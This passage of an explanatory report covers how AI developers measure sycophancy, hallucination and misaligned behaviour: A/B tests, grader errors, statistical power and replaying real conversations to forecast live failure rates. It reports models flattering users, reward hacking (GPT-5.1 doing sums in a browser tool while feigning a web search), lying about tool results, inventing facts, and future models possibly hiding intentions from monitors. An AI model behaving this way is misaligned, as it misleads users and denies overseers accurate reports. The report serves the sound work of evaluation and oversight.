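where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability to expect among *n* prompts. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it to larger numbers.

Most of the experiments used prompts asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to help decide whether any user is likely to get dangerous instructions, but too imprecise to judge whether a new model is slightly more sycophantic. The forecasts also rely on a line fitted to ten points, so they are sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

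Neither method replaces a sample of real traffic. Angell's group estimated the risk of a given prompt and found that harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. Jones's group assumed that test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, which is not true of a set of hard prompts.

### Information that graders lack

All these corrections assume that human labels are correct, which can be a mistake for hallucination. OpenAI's staff found that their grader tended to catch errors that people had missed, so correcting it to match the human labels would have made it less accurate.

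When grading sycophancy, people reading a transcript are missing the same information as a model grader. If a user says their partner lied, neither can tell whether that is true or what the user left out. If both accept a one-sided story, their labels will match and the correction formula will change nothing. A test with invented users can avoid this problem because its author can decide what happened and tell the grader.

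Graders also rarely learn what happened after the conversation. A user might ignore flattering advice or leave a partner because of it, and the transcript often ends at the same point either way. Even within a conversation, a harmful pattern may not be obvious in any one reply, and the graders that Williams and colleagues used labeled only the last reply. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages, or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

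Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some behaviors are hard to identify without it. Williams's group counts a reply as containing fabricated facts if it presents something as true that the model's reasoning indicates is false. A grader that sees only the reply can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error in predicting live rates of misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

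Even developers may lose some of this advantage. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, and Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is significantly less legible than its predecessor's. If a monitor with few false flags caught 84% of one model's deception but only 42% of the next model's, the flagged rate would halve without any change in behavior. In a September 2026 update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring. Developers should therefore measure the monitor's sensitivity again on known examples of a new model's deception before reporting that the model is less deceptive.

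## A/B tests and user approval

Even with a perfect grader, a company usually needs an A/B test to separate the effect of a new model from changes in what users ask. It also has to decide what to compare between the two groups, and both OpenAI and Meta have compared how much users liked the replies.

### What random assignment establishes

In an A/B test, the company assigns each user to a version at random and keeps the user on that version throughout. It also chooses an outcome to measure, which *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls the overall evaluation criterion. The paper describes a Microsoft test of six designs for a home-search box. The outcome was average revenue per user, and the best design raised it by almost 10%.

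The test then runs for a fixed period. Kohavi's group treat a week as the minimum, because people behave differently on different days. At the end, the company calculates the outcome for each user and compares the two groups' averages.

Write $Y_i(B)$ for the outcome that user *i* would have with the new version and $Y_i(A)$ for the outcome with the old one. Nobody can observe both for the same person in the same week. But the average effect,

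$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(B)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i(A)],$$

requires only two averages. Because chance decided who received version B, those users are a random sample of everyone in the test, and their average outcome estimates the first term. The other group's average estimates the second.

An A/B test result applies only to the outcome the company chose to measure. Suppose a new version raises the share of replies that get a thumbs-up from 1.0% to 1.2%, and the share that are sycophantic from 2% to 4%. A company that records only ratings will correctly conclude that users like the new version better, but it won't detect the increase in sycophancy. Neither outcome shows whether users made better decisions. The company would have to measure that separately, perhaps by asking users a few weeks later.

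Ratings can be misleading even as a measure of approval, because users don't rate most replies. If the old version gets 100 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, 67% of its ratings are positive. A warmer version might prompt another 50 satisfied users to click thumbs-up, which would raise the figure to 75% even if nobody was more satisfied than before.

A change in how the product records behavior can also look like a change in the behavior itself. Microsoft once added code to Bing that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. This slowed the site slightly, but recorded clicks rose because the delay gave more click records time to arrive. Some browsers had been dropping these records when people left the page quickly. To catch such problems, Kohavi and colleagues recommend A/A tests, which give both groups the same version. At the usual 5% level, about one A/A test in twenty should show a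 significant difference. If many more do, something is wrong with the system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in both offline evaluations and an A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In training with reward signals, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely.

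Adding a reward signal can change which reply scores highest. In an invented example, an honest reply about a quarrel scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins on the main signal alone, but if user ratings get 30% of the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, but it believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

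In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times used interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct the decision to launch the update. Engineers made many versions of it and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

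| Check before launch | Result | Did it measure sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best candidates | No, they mostly covered malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked it and returned more often | No |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Only through their impressions |

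OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require models to take a sycophancy test before release. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI's offline results for GPT-4o agreed with its live results, but this agreement was not evidence about sycophancy because neither measured it.

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test result. In either case, OpenAI gave more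 weight to users' positive response than to testers' doubts.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

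The A/B test may have measured approval correctly despite the complaints. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whereas the test averaged over everyone in it. A version can win if most people like it slightly more, even if a minority finds it unbearable. After the launch, users could also share embarrassing replies publicly, and flattery comes across differently when people see many examples of it than when they receive a single compliment.

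In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, it identified the missing sycophancy tests. The second explanation seems more useful, because long-term satisfaction still measures approval, and a user can be happy for months with advice that is making a relationship worse.

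Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the offline evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. The testers were right about HH, but it is hard to judge how much weight their unease deserved without knowing how often they felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy directly by grading the replies in the A/B test, as it did for GPT-5 a few months later.

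Returning to the previous version, which dated from March and was called GG internally, did not remove the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. If an A/B test had compared HH only with GG, even a direct measure of sycophancy would have shown how much more sycophantic HH was, but not that GG was already too sycophantic.

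### Do people prefer sycophantic replies?

The GPT-4o test can't show how much users liked the flattery itself, because the update changed many things at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their imagined actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

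Participants then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares the ratings of people who received sycophantic replies with those of the other group.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
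| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Of the participants who received sycophantic replies, 50% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the other participants. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. When the experiments compared chatbots, participants also trusted the sycophantic one more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. An A/B test that counted ratings or return visits would probably favor the sycophantic chatbot, even though it left people less willing to apologize.

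Making the replies warmer did not change people's judgments of the conflict, which suggests that the affirmation mattered more than the friendly tone. But nobody established who had been in the right in the live chats, so some participants who felt more justified may have been correct. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, so they show that people prefer affirmation to disapproval, but not that they want a chatbot to flatter them more than it already does.

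*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to value accuracy over agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to value accuracy finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the one without special instructions 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. All four did about equally well on questions without this pressure.

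Two hundred people then each discussed public issues, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the four versions. The accurate version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on five-point scales, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. It also scored lowest on respect. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written. Their emails improved by similar amounts with every version, including the more agreeable ones. But the emails were short and fairly easy, so good criticism could do little to improve them. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbots' tone as well as how much they agreed with users. The researchers also measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed, so the ratings don't show that anyone knowingly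 chose a wrong answer over a right one.

Sycophancy caused clearer harm in a study of novices working on technical problems. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot changed more of the novices' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic chatbot did.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Its 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before each choice, they said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chat.

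The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings and brought the two sides' choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their leanings less, but it did not push the two sides further apart than having no chat at all. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that fewer wanted to use it again.

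These findings fit together better once the comparisons are lined up:

| Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Which people rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproving (Cheng and colleagues) | Affirming | More sycophantic |
| Told to value accuracy (Naveed and Fain) | Ordinary | More sycophantic |
| Ordinary (Naveed and Fain) | Told to be sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Ordinary (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Told to be more sycophantic | Less sycophantic |

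Approval seems to rise with sycophancy up to about the level of current chatbots, then level off or fall. If so, approval signals may not push companies toward ever more flattery, but a company that made its chatbot less flattering would lose approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an example of this pressure from October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

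The level of support people prefer probably also depends on the subject. They may want more after a fight with a partner than when choosing investments, and an average over all conversations would hide that difference.

### A live test of Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a test at Meta in which approval rose while another measure of quality fell. Users of Meta's chatbot could add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would receive one. They then trained two new versions of the chatbot, using these predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

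| Version | Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions in the A/B test | Helpfulness score, offline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a love reaction when a conversation ends warmly, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where sycophancy is a particular concern.

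Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score predicted offline on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. Offline and live measures of behavior usually agree much less closely, though ten versions is a small sample. However, the prediction model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from nonfactual ones, so Meta could forecast approval accurately without learning whether the replies were true.

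### Short tests and long-term outcomes

An approval signal can rise during a test even if the change will eventually drive users away. In one Bing experiment, a bug showed people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting monthly queries into three factors:

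$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

People should return to a good search engine for more sessions but need fewer queries in each. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the outcome it measured. In the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that judging success by revenue alone could encourage a company to fill its site with ads.

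The same decomposition applies to chatbot messages. A model that hallucinates may receive more messages per session because people have to correct it. But Bing's solution doesn't work as well for chatbots, because people may return out of dependence. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, but a company still can't assume that a rise in daily use is good for its users.

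Some harms take months to appear in any business measure. Greg Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were making customers less happy and eventually reducing revenue.

Sharma and colleagues separated Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or decisions from those that had done so. Thumbs-up rates were well below the baseline when the distortion had affected the user's value judgments or actions, but still above it when the distortion had affected beliefs about reality. Perhaps people come to regret a message they sent on bad advice, but have no reason to complain about a false belief they have accepted. If so, asking for ratings later might reveal bad decisions but not false beliefs.

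Companies often worry about novelty effects, in which people use a feature more because it is new, and the opposite, in which people need time to get used to a change. Kohavi's group found that most apparent cases were noise. In a three-week test of a change that has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end. As more data arrives, the result drifts back toward zero, which can look as if users were starting to like the change. To check for a real novelty effect, a company can look only at new users, who never used the old version.

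Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which such an effect turned a significant result into a significant result in the opposite direction. Another week of testing therefore probably would not have reversed GPT-4o's popularity in the A/B test. The result for the Amazon ads did reverse, but it took months.

Running a test longer also does not always make its results more precise. For sessions per user at Bing, adding users reduced the margin of error on the percentage change, but extending the test over a month barely did, because differences between users grew along with the amount of data.

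An experiment can also bias later ones. A bug once gave a group of Bing users a very bad experience, and their behavior had not fully recovered three months later. Reassigning users to groups before each test prevents such a group from biasing the next comparison. This may matter even more for chatbots with memory, because a flattering version's replies could stay in a user's history after the test ends and influence the version that replaces it.

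### Repeated replies and many outcomes

A thousand replies to a thousand people contain more information than a thousand replies to ten people, because replies to the same person tend to resemble one another. If each user receives *m* replies and the outcomes of two replies to the same user have a correlation of ρ, the number of replies needed grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With ten replies per user and a correlation of 0.1 between replies to the same user, a test needs 1.9 times as many replies as it would if they were independent. The factor is larger if a few people account for much of the use.

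In Meta's test, Han and colleagues assigned users at random but calculated statistical significance as if each of the million prompts in a group were independent. On that assumption, the moderate version's 9.7% increase in Love reactions had a p-value of 0.034. If each user sent ten prompts and reactions from the same user had a correlation of only 0.02, the increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's 28% increase would remain significant even if the correlation made the variance almost nine times as large. Kohavi's group avoids the problem by calculating one outcome per user and comparing users.

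Companies also tend to measure many outcomes at once. A company that checks 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the new model changes nothing. *A Dirty Dozen*, a Microsoft paper, warns that misinterpreting metrics can lead companies to release harmful changes. The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes.

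In Naveed and Fain's study, people who talked to the accurate chatbot had about five times the odds of losing confidence in their opinion compared with those who used the ordinary one. That comparison was significant by itself, but after a correction for the number of outcomes in the study, the overall difference in lost confidence between versions had a p-value of 0.056.

Corrections reduce false alarms but make real changes easier to miss. For safety outcomes, missing a real increase may be worse than investigating a false one, so a company might reasonably require less evidence to flag a harm than to claim a benefit. It should set those evidence standards and choose the main outcomes before it sees the results.

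### When "no increase" can hide a real one

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a change of a given size. To compare two rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_B - p_A)^2}$$

independent replies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose a model gives harassing replies at a rate of 50 per 100,000, and the new version raises this to 60. The bracket is about 0.0011 and the difference is 0.0001, so

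$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0011}{0.0001^2} \approx 860{,}000$$

replies per group. If the company also corrects for 20 outcomes, it needs about 1.6 million.

A failure confined to unusual conversations is far harder to detect. When OpenAI replaced its June model with GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of acceptable replies in simulated self-harm conversations fell by 6.6 percentage points. Suppose the same drop occurred in real conversations of that kind, that they made up one conversation in 10,000, and that the company graded one reply from each conversation. The overall failure rate would rise by only 0.066 × 0.0001, or 0.66 per 100,000. If it had been 5 per 100,000, it would now be 5.66, and

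$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0001066}{0.0000066^2} \approx 19 \text{ million}$$

replies per group. This is about 27 times as many as the 700,000 replies that Williams and colleagues used to study GPT-5.4's live failure rates.

With a million replies per group, about the size of Meta's test, a company would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting that increase. For the company to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the rate would have to rise from 5 to more than 8 per 100,000. Grading errors make detection harder. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of good replies, detecting the smaller increase would take about 380 million replies per group.

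For several models from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported worse test results but no increase in failures in online experiments. The online findings could be accurate even if the models got worse in the conversations that the tests imitate. They could also be accurate because nothing got worse. A margin of error would help readers judge how large an increase the experiments could have missed. If each group had 50 failures in a million replies, the estimated increase would be zero, but the 95% interval would still include a rise of about 20 per million, or 40%.

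A company can learn more from the same traffic by looking only at the relevant conversations. In the simulated self-harm conversations, failures rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. Detecting that rise would take about 220 such conversations per group. If one in 10,000 conversations is of this kind, the company would have to screen about 2.2 million per group to find them, far fewer than 19 million.

The screening has to treat both groups alike, so the company should select conversations by the user's first message, before either model has replied. If it used the whole conversation, a model that encouraged people to talk about self-harm could add milder cases to its sample and appear safer than it was. Selecting by first message would miss people who raise the subject later, and whether they do may depend on the model's earlier replies.

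## Forecasting live rates by replaying real conversations

An A/B test can measure a new model's failure rate only after real users have received its replies. Replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, estimates that rate before release. The developer takes conversations that users had with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and grades it.

### How replay works

Williams and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

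1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write a grader for each new kind, then freeze all the graders. The share of replies that each one flags is the forecast.
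5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on its live conversations and report how far off the forecasts were.

For example, if the new model answers 200,000 messages and a grader flags 80 of the replies, the forecast is 40 per 100,000.

A live rate depends on the conversations, the system and the grader. Replay uses the old model's conversations in place of the new model's, and an imitation of the live product in place of the real one, but it keeps the same grader. This makes the forecast easy to check, but the forecast predicts how often the grader will flag a failure, which may differ from the true failure rate. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast and the live rate could match perfectly while both are half the true rate.

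### Forecasting the direction of change

OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each forecast needs an older model's conversations, so these four releases gave three forecasts. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind. OpenAI already had the live results for the other two when it ran the replay.

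The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Two of them, reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs and encouraging emotional reliance, are close to sycophancy, which had no category of its own. "Fabricated facts" and "concealed uncertainty" are the closest to hallucination.

Of the 13 large changes in disallowed content (those by a factor of at least 1.5), replay correctly predicted the direction of 12, compared with seven for the hard prompts. Replay's one miss was sexual content at GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of about a third but the live rate rose by two thirds. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

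Replay's advantage over hard prompts, 12 correct cases against seven, is less certain than it looks because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. Replay was right in all five, but three of those were extremism cases in which the hard prompts gave a tie. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about one time in 16. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

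These predictions compare the new model's replayed rate with the old model's replayed rate, not the old model's live rate. The choice of baseline can change the forecast a lot. When GPT-5.2 answered its own users' conversations again in the test environment, the grader flagged 37.6 replies per 100,000 for harassment, although the live rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5. Comparing that with GPT-5.2's live rate would predict a fall of about a third, while comparing it with GPT-5.2's replayed rate would predict almost no change. GPT-5.4's live rate was 63.4, a small rise from GPT-5.2's.

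### Forecasting the rate itself

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and the live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts are, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and almost any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's live rates would stay the same. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

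The table shows nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
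| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast succeeded most clearly for lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The live rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it, an estimate OpenAI would not have gotten from a set of hard prompts.

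Other forecasts were too low, by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts, three for emotional reliance and 21 for calculator hacking. A developer who compared the fabrication forecast with GPT-5.2's live rate would have expected fabrications to fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

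Before the results came in, they had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change. To test it, they scored each forecast with

$$L(p) = -\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the share of live replies that the grader flagged. The score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave a p-value of 0.66.

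A few categories determined this result because errors on common failures affect the score most. Replay's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With so few influential categories, the test can't establish that replay is no better than assuming no change, but OpenAI has not shown an overall improvement.

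OpenAI emphasizes that replay did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay's forecast was closer than the previous rate in eight of those 11 categories, and in three of the nine that changed less. But this comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to be off by at least that factor in the first group. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so they can't dismiss a false alarm about a category that will turn out to be stable.

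### Three versions of the forecast

The GPT-5.4 forecasts went through three versions. Williams and colleagues registered the first on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until the following day. The categories, scoring rule and statistical tests stayed the same.

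After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. One was a programming error in the estimates based on hard prompts, and fixing it made those estimates more accurate. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's live rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

| Forecast | Better than the previous rate | p-value | Better than hard prompts | p-value |
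|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors fixed | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 would normally count as significant, but the team rightly says it should not be called confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The only forecasts that OpenAI made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

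Replay is probably still better than hard prompts at estimating rates, since its average score was better in all three versions. More than half of its final advantage came from nonviolent wrongdoing and extremism, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts. A larger set of hard prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the best argument for replay, but it is also the behavior that replay forecast least accurately. GPT-5.1 would do sums in its browser tool while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. It was the most common misaligned behavior the study found in GPT-5.1.

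Nobody had a test for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI later had GPT-5.1 answer users' questions from GPT-5's conversations, and an automated search for new kinds of failure found the behavior in its answers. The older conversations only needed to include the ordinary questions that led GPT-5.1 to do this, not examples of calculator hacking.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the search in hindsight, and finding one common behavior is weak evidence that the search would find a rare one. A similar search of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kinds of misalignment, so there was nothing new for replay to find in that release.

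Finding a behavior is also easier than estimating how often it will occur. A few examples are enough to alert a developer, even if the replay environment suppresses most instances. In GPT-5.4, the live rate of calculator hacking was more than three times its GPT-5.2 rate, but replay put it at less than a sixth of that rate.

### Environment errors and outdated conversations

A replay forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the failure rate when model *A* answers conversations from model *B*'s deployment. Then

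$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{\text{live}}(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{\text{live}}(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the error of the actual forecast. On the right, the first ratio changes only the conversations, so it measures the error from using outdated ones. The second ratio keeps GPT-5.4's own conversations and changes only the environment.

Because the errors multiply, they can partly cancel. If outdated conversations made a forecast 50% too high and the environment then cut it in half, the forecast would be only 25% too low. A good forecast therefore doesn't prove that either part was accurate.

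Outdated conversations changed no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast's error. The other large errors followed the same pattern.

The team suspects that the main cause was the software OpenAI used to generate the replayed replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has since fixed this problem. Tools are a harder problem, because a live model's behavior can depend on what a search returns or whether a file is available. Behaviors that consist of misusing a tool, such as calculator hacking, are especially likely to change if the tool works differently.

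Conversations change less abruptly. Most of the requests people send to one model are also sent to the next, though in different proportions. But this test covered only one ordinary upgrade, and the team warns that the 2.5 might be much larger if a company added a major new feature.

More recent conversations might improve the forecasts. The newest ones replayed from GPT-5.2's deployment were from January 31, almost six weeks before OpenAI began measuring GPT-5.4's live rates on March 12. The team sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent data would have been better.

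Developers can also correct for a stable environment error. Instead of using the replayed rate directly, they can multiply the old model's live rate by the change that replay predicts:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{live}}(\text{old}) \times \frac{r(\text{new} \to \text{old})}{r(\text{old} \to \text{old})}.$$

For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the live rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI published all the necessary rates, the geometric mean error is a factor of about 1.6 for assuming no change, 1.5 for replay and 1.4 for this combination. The improvement is small and was calculated after the results were known. The combination also did worse than plain replay on sexual content and nonviolent wrongdoing. Still, it uses information that a developer already has, and it would make sense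 to register it as a forecast for a future release.

### Simulating tools

Replay is harder for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. By the time a developer replays the task, the files and websites involved may have changed. Letting an unreleased model use the real systems during the replay would also be dangerous, since it could delete data or leak secrets.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. When the new model runs a command, this simulator writes the response. Williams and colleagues gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. If a command needs only the code, the simulator can run it in the copy and return the real result.

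The realism test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it.

The 49.5% shows only that this judge couldn't distinguish the simulation from reality. A better check is whether the failure rates match. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misaligned behavior were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

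### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's main study because it uses private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three models and compared the results with live ChatGPT rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

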